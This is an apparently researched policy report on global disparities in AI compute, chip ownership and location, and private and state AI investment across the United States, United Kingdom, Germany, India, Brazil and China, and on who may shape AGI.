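# Global disparities in AI research capacity, computing power and funding, and who shapes AGI

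## What compute is and why five countries are compared

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or China. People in most countries use these systems and many governments regulate them, but very few countries have the machines and money to build one. Several of these companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. If they succeed, whoever builds AGI or controls the resources needed to build it may have outsized influence over what it does and whom it serves. Comparing the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, India and Brazil is one way to find out how far that is true.

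### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers train a model by running a huge amount of text, images and other data through a mathematical network and repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its outputs. After training, the model responds to users in a process called inference, which continues for as long as people use the model. Training and inference both require compute, a term that refers to computing power and also to the chips that supply it.

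Researchers often attribute AI progress to compute, data and algorithms. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts the recent growth of training compute at about fivefold a year, of training data at 3.6-fold and of algorithmic efficiency at threefold. The efficiency gain means that a developer needs roughly a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same level of performance. If the compute and efficiency trends both held, a cluster of chips just big enough for this year's largest training run would supply a fifth of the compute needed for next year's, and less than a hundredth of that needed in three years. A country trying to catch up would therefore need more compute each year to reach the frontier, even as it needed less to match this year's best model.

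All of this depends on skilled people, electricity and money. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes compute, large datasets and expertise as concentrated in the West, especially in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, with China as the notable exception. It also cites a 2024 forecast that training a prominent model would cost $1 billion by 2027.

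Compute differs from the other ingredients of AI in being physical. Data can be copied, researchers can emigrate and published algorithms can be used anywhere, but a chip sits in one building, draws power there and does one customer's work at a time. This makes compute easier to count than talent, and easier for a government to tax, subsidise or block at a border. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match the total computing power of a mixed stock of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the world had more than 15 million of these units, and that the hardware needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City consumes. Epoch AI, the research group that made the estimate from financial reports and analysts' figures, also finds that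 capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

### One chip, from design to rental

An AI chip is a processor for AI work, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Nvidia designs its chips in California but owns no factory, and relies heavily on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. The Henry Fund (2025), a university investment fund in Iowa, lists that reliance among the main risks to Nvidia's business, since trouble in Taiwan would interrupt its supplies. TSMC depends in turn on the Dutch firm ASML, which has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet lithography tools, the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Making an Nvidia chip therefore involves at least three countries. Nvidia and TSMC are typical of the industry. According to the survey *Sovereign AI* (2025), American firms design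 most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.

Finished AI chips are installed in servers in data centres, where they usually work in groups. One liquid-cooled Nvidia system joins 72 Blackwell GPUs to 36 general-purpose processors, and a frontier training run uses many such systems. The data centre needs a large power supply and cooling. Its owner is often a hyperscaler, one of the few companies with very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

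Most hyperscalers keep some of their chips for their own use and rent out the rest. A cloud provider divides the world into regions, each with one or more "availability zones". Customers choose a zone and pay for time on its chips, which they use remotely.

The chips a cloud zone offers matter as much as whether a country has a zone. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes economic statistics, sorts cloud chips by what they can do. An H100 can train a model. An older or smaller chip such as the Nvidia A10 can fine-tune one, which means adapting an existing model with further training, and a T4 can only run a finished model. A country whose zones offer nothing better than a T4 can use other people's models but has no domestic cloud on which to make its own. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats three labels from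 similar earlier mapping work: a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly deploy it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The labels are useful but coarse. The OECD classes each zone by the best chip on offer and has no data on how many there are, so a zone with a few H100s is classed the same as one with fifty thousand.

### Where it stands, who owns it, who uses it, whose law applies

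Suppose an American cloud company owns the chip and runs it in its own data centre near São Paulo, and a start-up in Berlin rents it to train a medical model. The laws of Brazil, the United States and Germany might all apply.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the legal claims that different states can make. Under the territorial principle, a state may claim authority over what happens on its soil, which gives Brazil a claim. Under the nationality principle, a state may claim authority over its citizens and companies abroad, which gives the United States one. American and Chinese laws oblige those countries' companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The country whose people the data belong to can also make a claim. None of these claims gives a government control by itself. Its ability to obtain the data or cut off a customer also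 depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and treaties.

To see how often such claims overlap, Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI purpose. This is a problem for governments that have paid to attract data centres in order to become more independent. The estimate is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, stops in the third quarter of 2024, and probably misses a good deal in China. Projects with no identifiable operator hold another 36% of the value, so the American share within this sample could be higher but hardly lower.

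The owners of compute are also not always its users. Five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but others use it too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rents most of its compute on long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI also notes that Google's chips serve its research laboratory Google DeepMind, the rest of the company and outside customers, while Meta owns chips and rents more. Estimates of use were scarce until recently. Epoch AI first published counts of chip sales and chip owners, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added figures on use for five leading developers only in September 2026. A claim that a country "has" a certain amount of compute may therefore be based on location, ownership, use or legal reach, and for most countries outside the United States these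 measures can give very different amounts.

### Sovereign AI

Many governments now spend money on sovereign AI, a state's effort to gain control over the chips, data, models or skills it depends on for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, defines the goal as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about how AI develops and operates within its jurisdiction. According to the survey, governments usually want computing power at home so that they can rely less on foreign providers, limit the reach of foreign law, and keep their agencies, researchers and firms supplied if a trade dispute or an export control cuts off foreign supply.

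*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) borrows a scheme with four pillars (data, compute, models and norms) and treats sovereignty in each as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign suppliers. *Sovereign AI* describes a much stricter version, which requires a state to have its own data centres, its own chip factories and control over how models behave. Not even the United States meets that standard, since its best chips come from Taiwan and the tools to make them come from the Netherlands. The sliding scale is more useful. It also allows a distinction between storing data in a country and controlling it, which political speeches tend to blur. A law that keeps data inside the country (data localisation) gives the state rather little control if a foreign company runs the servers.

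### The five countries, and China

| Country | Population (millions) | Income per head, 2025 (US$) | World Bank income group | Population × income (US$ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 342 | 88,810 | High | 30.4 |
| Germany | 83 | 60,200 | High | 5.0 |
| United Kingdom | 69 | 54,550 | High | 3.8 |
| Brazil | 214 | 10,550 | Upper-middle | 2.3 |
| India | 1,429 | 2,760 | Lower-middle | 3.9 |
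| China | 1,405 | 14,230 | Upper-middle | 20.0 |

Income here means gross national income, the total a country's residents earn at home and abroad. The World Bank converts it to dollars at smoothed exchange rates and reclassifies countries by income every July. Its *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists six moves to a higher group in the latest round, none by a country in the table. According to Our World in Data, the high-income group now starts above $14,375 per person and the upper-middle-income group at $4,636. India and Brazil are emerging economies, which here means low- and middle-income countries with a growing industrial and technical base.

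The last column multiplies income per head by population, using population figures from 2025 and 2026. India's total income is about the same as Britain's but is spread over twenty times as many people. The four smaller economies together total about half the American figure. Dollar totals at market exchange rates understate living standards in India, where rent and wages are low, but they are the right measure for buying imported chips because Nvidia does not charge less where rents are lower.

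Comparing these countries helps test different explanations for what holds some of them back. Britain and Germany are rich and have strong universities, so if they trail the United States by a wide margin, general wealth cannot be the whole reason. Comparing the two is also useful because Germany makes many of its rules jointly with the rest of the European Union and Britain no longer does. India and Brazil have far less money per person and large populations, though India has nearly seven times as many people as Brazil.

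The comparison has to include China, whose income per head is $145 below the high-income line. According to a passage on the site Human Progress, China is nonetheless a global leader in AI and spends a larger share of its output on research than many European countries do. Without China, a reader might conclude that only high-income countries can build frontier models. China is also the main target of American export controls on chips, which would be hard to explain in a comparison with only one large power.

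### What it means to shape AGI

AGI has no agreed definition. Negele and colleagues define it as "AI systems matching or exceeding humans at most economically useful cognitive work", and acknowledge that some researchers avoid the term. Others prefer "transformative AI", which is defined by the size of its effects (something like a second industrial revolution) rather than by specific abilities. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a more demanding definition that includes general robotics. The choice of definition can change the expected arrival date by years. This report uses the looser meaning given at the start, a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and doesn't tie it to a single test. The exact definition matters less for comparing countries than for forecasting, because much the same companies, chips and laws are involved whichever one is used.

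"Shaping" AGI can refer to at least five powers. One is the power to build the systems, which means choosing which models to train, what to train them on, and which safeguards to use. Companies hold this power directly, while a government holds it only to the extent that it can direct or restrain the companies on its territory.

Countries can also influence AI by controlling its inputs. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, but it can affect who gets advanced chips through ASML. Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could use this kind of influence freely, given how its partners might react. Making rules is another source of power. Okolo and Raji point to the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of European Union law to spread to countries that had no part in writing it. They also argue that large technology companies set their own standards simply because everybody else has to build on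 their products.

Supplying the data and labour used to train models is the weakest of the five powers. People write the text, label the pictures and rate the answers, and a model trained on little data from a country tends to work badly there. But these suppliers have power only when they can refuse or set terms. Finally, governments, firms and hospitals decide where AI systems are used by buying, adapting or rejecting them. This gives a country of 1.4 billion people some influence even if it never trains a frontier model. The main disagreement is over how much the other four powers help a country that lacks the first.

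The evidence on that question varies widely in kind and quality. Hardware counts and financial records cover chips and money, publication and migration data cover researchers, and budgets and project documents cover the national programmes. Statutes and export rules show governments' formal powers. Usage data and field trials bear on who benefits, and records of international talks show who took part. The claim that resources lead to influence over AGI rests largely on theory, because nobody can yet observe that link.

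## Where AI chips and data centres are

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so every figure for a country's share is an estimate from indirect evidence. Researchers use customs records, chipmakers' accounts, news about individual data centres and cloud companies' lists of chips for rent. Customs records indicate where chips were shipped, while chipmakers' accounts indicate who bought them, and the buyer is often in another country.

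*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the whole AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished models, across 47 countries and territories, and finds the same split. Swiss companies hold nine of the recorded positions, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing, but its companies hold one.

### Following chips through customs

The newest estimate of where AI chips are is Epoch AI's, from October 2026. It combines customs records with production data for the chips that China makes itself. Trade statistics can be used to follow advanced AI chips because nearly all of them go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished silicon to its memory and connections, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in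 the United States and about 10% in China, leaving roughly 18% for all other countries combined.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, which is larger than its share of computing power. The average chip in China therefore has a bit more than half the computing power of the average chip worldwide. 何 attributes this to Chinese buyers' dependence on weaker chips and to export controls.

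The American share of new compute has been rising. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts it at 60–63% for each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026. The American share of all compute sold since 2022 is close to the 2025 figure because sales have grown so fast that the early years make up little of the total.

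Epoch AI's summary names only the United States and China. An explainer on chips and electricity by the Hindi news site ABP Live puts India's share of world compute at 1.6% and the United States' at 72%, but doesn't give a source for the Indian figure. If it is about right, the United States has about 190 times as much AI compute per person as India, but only 32 times as much income per person. Compared with China, the United States has about 30 times as much compute per person and 6 times as much income. In both cases the compute gap is five or six times the income gap, so differences in general wealth can't fully explain it, at least for countries this poor.

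Customs records can be unreliable because traders fill them in. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chips that enter Malaysia legally and are then smuggled out can still be counted as being there.

### How fast the total grows

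The total against which shares of world compute are measured is growing very quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and with Nvidia's H100 newly on the market. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

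When the world total grows this fast, a country can expand its computing power substantially and still lose share. The world's compute tripled in 2025, so a country that started the year with 1% of it and increased its own stock by half would have ended the year with 0.5%.

The unit of measurement affects these figures too. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the number for an H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which both matter for inference. By another estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long, multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute grew 2.6-fold. Measuring in H100-equivalents therefore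 seems to understate how well newer hardware serves users. A country with mostly older chips probably has a smaller share of the world's inference capacity than of its compute.

### Clusters known from public reports

A second way to estimate where AI chips are is to list the large clusters, which are groups of chips that work together as one system. Pilz and colleagues (2025) built a database of these clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Each entry records the chips, the owner, the country, the power supply and how certain the information is, with links to press releases and news reports. When the number of chips is undisclosed, the researchers often estimate it from the site's electrical power.

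In the spring of 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the database and China 15%. Pilz and colleagues note that the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles. Their earlier strength came largely from machines that governments and universities bought for weather forecasting, physics and engineering. Large American companies now build most of the leading AI systems, on budgets that few public laboratories could match.

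The database misses most of the world's compute. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a short technology brief, puts its coverage at 10–20% of global cluster performance, citing Epoch AI's documentation. There is no particular reason to expect the missing systems to be spread across countries like the known ones, so comparisons between countries may be skewed. Chinese operators publish little. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who use the same data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds and separate planned clusters from working ones.

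The estimate for the United States is still fairly solid, because the customs and cluster methods share few inputs yet give similar results, 72% and 75%. The small shares are much less certain, since a handful of unreported data centres could double one of them.

MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, adds that the European Union has under 5% of AI computing power and all remaining countries together have about 5%. These are the best available upper bounds for Germany and the United Kingdom, respectively. Germany's national income is about a sixth of America's, yet the whole European Union has less than a fifteenth of America's compute. Britain's income is about an eighth of America's, but the group of remaining countries, including Britain, India, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, has only about a fifteenth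 of America's compute. Even if the database misses half of what these countries have, they hold far less compute than the size of their economies would suggest, so the gap affects rich countries as well as poor ones.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI uses sales to estimate who owns AI chips. It converts the revenue that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs) report from AI chips into numbers of chips, then uses company disclosures, analysts' reports and news to divide them among buyers. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities and reports the median result.

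By this method, Epoch AI found that the five big American hyperscalers raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta had about a tenth. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

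The 71% is close to the 72% in the customs estimate only by coincidence. The hyperscalers keep many of their chips in other countries, and other American companies, such as SpaceX and the cloud firm CoreWeave, own large clusters inside the United States. The ownership data do not include chip locations. They also group a sizeable minority of chips under other owners, a category that would include most British, German, Indian and Brazilian companies, so there is no ownership share for any of these four countries.

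Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use, because a seller may book revenue when it delivers a chip to a server assembler, months before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

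### Who uses them

Estimates of chip use are the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) bases its estimates on developers' disclosures about their electricity and on reports of their spending, and the ranges are wide. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The true figure for Google DeepMind could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips.

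These medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the compute then running, assuming chips take one quarter to install. Adding medians is crude, but the result agrees with Epoch AI's own judgement that the five companies used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest probably runs the systems that choose advertisements and posts, models from smaller developers, and AI for images, biology or robotics. Because five companies could train the leading models with well under half of the world's chips, a large share of world compute does not necessarily mean a large share of frontier development.

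The same companies' compute is growing faster than the world total. OpenAI's rose about 17-fold in two years, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration, not a forecast, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute between them and their share grows by a third each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This suggests that compute could become more concentrated among companies even if countries' shares stayed the same.

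A country's share of AI compute depends on whether chips are counted by the user's head office, by owner or by location. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, so a count by head office would credit Britain with about a tenth of the AI compute running in the world at the end of 2025. A count by owner assigns the same chips to the United States, because Google owns DeepMind and most of the chips it uses. A count by location assigns them to the countries that host the data centres. British ministers who describe the country as home to one of the largest users of AI compute would therefore be right, as would critics who call its share marginal.

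### Three figures for China

China's share is about 15% in the cluster database, 10% in the customs estimate and 5% in the ownership data. The figures differ partly because of dates and coverage, but smuggling probably explains much of the gap between the last two, since the ownership data leave out chips that reached China in breach of export controls. Epoch AI estimates separately that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the legally bought chips raises China's share of world sales from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%, close to the customs figure. The full range gives a share of about 7% to 13%.

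None of the three includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rentals supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and about a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, as much as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Many of the chips are in Southeast Asia, so a count by location attributes them to the host country.

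Chinese developers use more compute than their country hosts, but Indian developers may use less. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (October 2026) finds that India is building AI compute faster than it can use it, and that much of the existing capacity stands idle despite subsidised prices.

### Buildings, electricity and cloud regions

The number of data centres in a country is a poor guide to its AI computing capacity, because most data centres do ordinary computing, such as storing files and running websites, and their sizes vary enormously. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee each count as one data centre, but Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

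Electrical capacity is a better measure of size. Mint's *The great compute buildout* reports that the capacity of India's working data centres grew from about 375 megawatts in 2020 to nearly 1.8 gigawatts by the first half of 2026, and that the country has about 3% of the world's capacity. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The Indian total covers every kind of data centre, so the country's AI capacity must be smaller, which is roughly consistent with the unattributed 1.6% figure.

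Forecasts of electricity demand do not suggest that the gaps will close soon. According to ABP Live, the International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. The United States would account for 240 terawatt-hours of the increase, China for 175 and Europe for 45.

Universities and start-ups without their own data centres depend on the chips they can rent. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024), at Oxford, took a census of the regions in which the largest cloud companies operate and introduced three labels for countries. In the "Compute North", cloud regions offer chips fit for training. In the "Compute South", they offer only chips better suited to inference, and in the "Compute Desert", they offer no AI chips at all.

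The same researchers' 2025 follow-up also identified the home countries of the companies that run each cloud region and designed its chips. An Amazon region near São Paulo with Nvidia chips is Brazilian by territory but American by operator and chip designer. The follow-up found AI chips in public cloud regions in 32 countries, about one in six worldwide. Brazil was the only one in South America. All five countries compared here are among the 32.

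Anyone can check the census against cloud companies' published lists. But like the OECD's classification, it gives no quantities. It also leaves out private clusters, including some of the largest training sites, and machines that governments run for their own researchers.

Stanford HAI's AI Index counted 44 state-backed AI clusters in Europe and Central Asia, 8 in Latin America and 2 in South Asia. These figures are better evidence of what governments have chosen to do than of how much compute a region has. A cluster with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with tens of thousands, and the count excludes purely private projects, which matter a great deal in India. Latin America's higher count therefore does not show that it has more compute than South Asia. The totals are also not broken down by country.

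### A ranking that counted unbuilt data centres

A ranking of countries for 2025 listed the United States at 39.7 million H100-equivalents. *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža, presents this figure as existing compute and gives a total of 79 million for the top ten countries. Chipmakers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of that year.

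Mreža credits Epoch AI's cluster database, which lists planned sites beside working ones. The country totals, as Voronoi, a site for data graphics, reports them, nearly match the entries that Epoch AI marks as planned:

| Country | Total in the ranking (million H100-equivalents) | Planned sites in the database (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | at least 36 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23 | 22.5 |
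| Saudi Arabia | 7 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The match is too close to be chance. The ranking evidently included data centres that did not exist, some due only in 2030 or 2031. Half of the American total comes from one rumoured Meta campus of 20 million H100-equivalents, which the database marks as "Unlikely". The total for the Emirates seems to count some chips twice, since it includes both a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a 1-gigawatt project within it. Nearly all of India's total comes from one private site planned for 2027.

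The error also explains why the ranking gives China only 400,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of France's total. The database contains very little about Chinese plans, so Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters. The ranking, however, compared what other countries hoped to have by 2030 with an incomplete list of what China had already built. This is a better explanation than Voronoi's, which attributes the low figure to older processors. Old chips could not account for it, because Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone is higher.

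The United Kingdom (120,000) and Germany (51,000) rank low partly because they had few giant projects planned in spring 2025. Finland, with 72,000, ranks above Germany. These totals are small and the database misses most systems, so one unreported data centre could reverse the order.

### The five countries side by side

The next table combines the estimates that passed these checks. The location figures come from Epoch AI's customs estimate for the United States and ABP Live for India, and the bounds on the others come from MUFG's chart. The cloud column uses the Oxford census, and the last column uses the AI Index, which counts by region. "Gap" means no usable figure.

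| Country | Share of world AI compute located there | Share owned by the country's companies | AI chips for rent in the public cloud | State-backed clusters in the wider region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% of supply since 2022 | 71% for five hyperscalers alone | Yes; quantity a gap | Gap |
| United Kingdom | Gap; part of about 5% for all countries outside the US, China and the EU | Gap | Yes; quantity a gap | 44 (Europe and Central Asia) |
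| Germany | Gap; part of under 5% for the EU | Gap | Yes; quantity a gap | 44 (Europe and Central Asia) |
| India | 1.6%, original source unclear | Gap | Yes; quantity a gap | 2 (South Asia) |
| Brazil | Gap; part of the same 5% as the UK | Gap | Yes, the only host in South America; quantity a gap | 8 (Latin America) |

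## Private investment and public spending

Companies announce funding rounds far more often than they disclose how many chips they have, so financial records cover more countries than hardware counts do. Stanford HAI's AI Index has the widest comparison that uses a single method, based on data from the analytics firm Quid. It counts private financing, such as venture capital (money that investors put into young companies in return for shares), for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Each deal is assigned to the country of the company receiving the money, regardless of where the investors are.

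### Private investment in 2025

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | Investment per head (US$) | Share of national income | Total, 2013–25 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 1,953 | 840 | 0.94% | 757.3 |
| China | 12.4 | 161 | 9 | 0.06% | 131.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 172 | 85 | 0.16% | 34.1 |
| India | 4.1 | 108 | 2.90 | 0.10% | 15.4 |
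| Germany | 3.9 | 92 | 47 | 0.08% | 17.2 |
| Brazil | under 1.0 | 33 at most | under 4.60 | under 0.05% | under 4.3 |

The per-head and income columns use the population and income figures given earlier for the five countries and China. National income is close enough to GDP for this purpose.

American companies received 83% of the world's $344.7 billion in private AI investment. Those in California received $218 billion, and those in the rest of the United States received about $68 billion, more than companies in all other countries combined. Companies in Colorado raised $19 billion, one and a half times as much as companies in China.

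The United States had 11 times as many newly funded companies as Britain but 48 times as much investment, so its deals must have been much larger. Only 28 deals worldwide exceeded $1 billion. OpenAI's $40 billion round was nearly seven times the British total for the year.

The gap is widest in generative AI, which includes the developers of large language models. American generative AI companies raised $163.6 billion, about 35 times as much as Chinese and European ones together. For AI of all kinds, the ratio was less than 9 to 1. Investors outside the United States fund other AI companies but put very little into those that might build a frontier model.

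Much of this lead is new. In 2025, American AI companies raised 38% of all the private money they have raised since 2013. China's total since 2013 is 17% of America's, but its 2025 figure is only 4% of America's.

Brazil's figures are upper limits because it is not among the fifteen countries that Stanford HAI lists, the last of which, Sweden, had $0.97 billion. Regional studies also suggest a low figure for Brazil. *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) finds that Latin America and the Caribbean produce 6.6% of world GDP but receive 1.12% of global AI investment. The newspaper columnist Oppenheimer, describing a study for the United Nations' economic commission for the region, puts investment in all of Latin America at $2.6 billion a year and reports that investment in Brazil fell between 2019 and 2023. The index reports a significant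 increase in Brazil since then, though no country in the region reaches the world average for AI investment relative to the size of its economy.

### How firm the ranking is

India ranks above Germany even though income per head is about 22 times higher in Germany, so the ranking does not follow a simple division between rich and poor countries. The two countries attract similar amounts of investment, which is less surprising given that India's total income is about four-fifths of Germany's.

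India may well have passed Germany in 2025, but Quid's data alone can't establish that. India's lead is only $0.2 billion, or about three deals of average size, and Germany is still ahead on the total since 2013. Angel One's *India’s Share of Global AI Funding Stands at 0.6% in 2025* (2026), an Indian broker's summary of data from the research firm CB Insights, puts India's AI funding at $1.34 billion, a third of Quid's figure.

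Britain's figure varies as much. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses a third database, Preqin, and counts $13.8 billion for British AI firms, more than twice Quid's figure. That would put Britain level with China ($13.9 billion), whereas in Quid's data China has twice Britain's total. Three deals made up about half of the OECD's British figure, so a database that classified them differently, or dated them to another year, would give a very different total.

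The United States leads whichever database is used, with 75% of the world total in Preqin's data, 83% in Quid's and 84% in CB Insights'. The ranking of the countries below it depends on definitions and on a few large deals, so a move of one or two places from year to year means little.

The OECD also traces where the money comes from. In 2025, British investors put $20.7 billion into AI firms worldwide, about 50% more than British AI firms received. American AI firms received $194 billion, while American investors put $124 billion into AI firms worldwide. Another $36 billion has no identified source. Even if all of that came from Americans, foreign investors must have put at least $34 billion into American AI firms. Since some British investment goes to AI firms abroad, Britain's problem is not simply a shortage of capital.

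### Per head and as a share of income

Investment of $285.9 billion in the United States comes to about $840 for each of its 342 million people, while India's $4.1 billion comes to just under $3 for each of its 1,429 million. The American figure is about 290 times India's per person, 70 times in total and only 9 times as a share of national income. All three ratios come from the same data, and which one is relevant depends on the question being asked.

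Total funding is the most relevant measure for building a frontier model, because a developer has to cover the full cost of a training run whether the country has 10 million people or a billion. But totals don't account for how many people the money has to serve, so India and Germany look alike.

Investment per head is a better guide to how much AI business there is for each person, such as start-ups to work for or local products to buy, but a poor guide to frontier capability. Germany has five times China's investment per head, yet nearly all the leading developers outside the United States are Chinese. Investment per head also doesn't show how unevenly the money is spread within a country. More than half of American states received less than $100 million each.

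The share of income measures how much a country invests relative to the size of its economy. India invests 0.10% of its income, a larger share than Germany or China. But even at the American share, countries with smaller economies would invest far less than the United States. Germany would invest about $47 billion a year and India about $37 billion, each less than a fifth of the American total. In the OECD's data for 2024, Israel matched the United States in venture investment relative to GDP, at just under 0.4%, but invested a far smaller sum.

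### What private investment leaves out

Quid's figures leave out most state money, which matters most for China. The Chinese government channels funds to companies through guidance funds, state-initiated investment funds meant both to earn a return and to serve government priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all private AI investment in China since 2013. Adding the two raises China's total from 17% to about 42% of the American private figure. The sum is rough, because the periods differ and some deals may appear in both counts, but it shows that the 23-to-1 ratio for 2025 overstates the American lead.

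The United States would probably still lead China in AI investment if Chinese state funds were counted. China's guidance funds spent an average of less than $8 billion a year over the period, though probably more than that in recent years. Adding this average to China's private investment in 2025 would still leave the United States with about 14 times as much. In March 2025 China announced a further state venture fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. Even if the fund spent all of it on AI in a single year, China's total would be about half of American private investment.

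The figures also leave out what established companies spend on AI from their own budgets, an omission that may be large in Germany. Germany's $3.9 billion includes money a start-up raises to sell AI software to a German carmaker, but not what the carmaker spends to build the same software itself. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that companies and public bodies in the European Union made up to €294 billion of AI-related investment in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital that went to AI firms worldwide that year. The estimate is new, so it needs caution, and it covers all kinds of AI-related assets.

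Finally, the figures exclude data centres that foreign companies build for themselves. Google plans to invest $6.4 billion in German cloud infrastructure from 2026 to 2029, and Microsoft's pledge of $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India is more than four times India's private AI investment in 2025. These projects increase a country's computing power without funding its own AI companies, and the foreign companies can still delay or shrink them.

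### The hyperscalers' own spending

The largest omission is the capital spending of the American hyperscalers. This spending pays for lasting assets, here mostly chips, buildings and power equipment. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a *Financial Times* report, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) at $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Their total for 2026 may reach $740 billion.

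Forecasts for the individual companies add up to almost the same amount. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* gives about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta. Some of this is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, though Amazon's chief executive said most of its spending would go to AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

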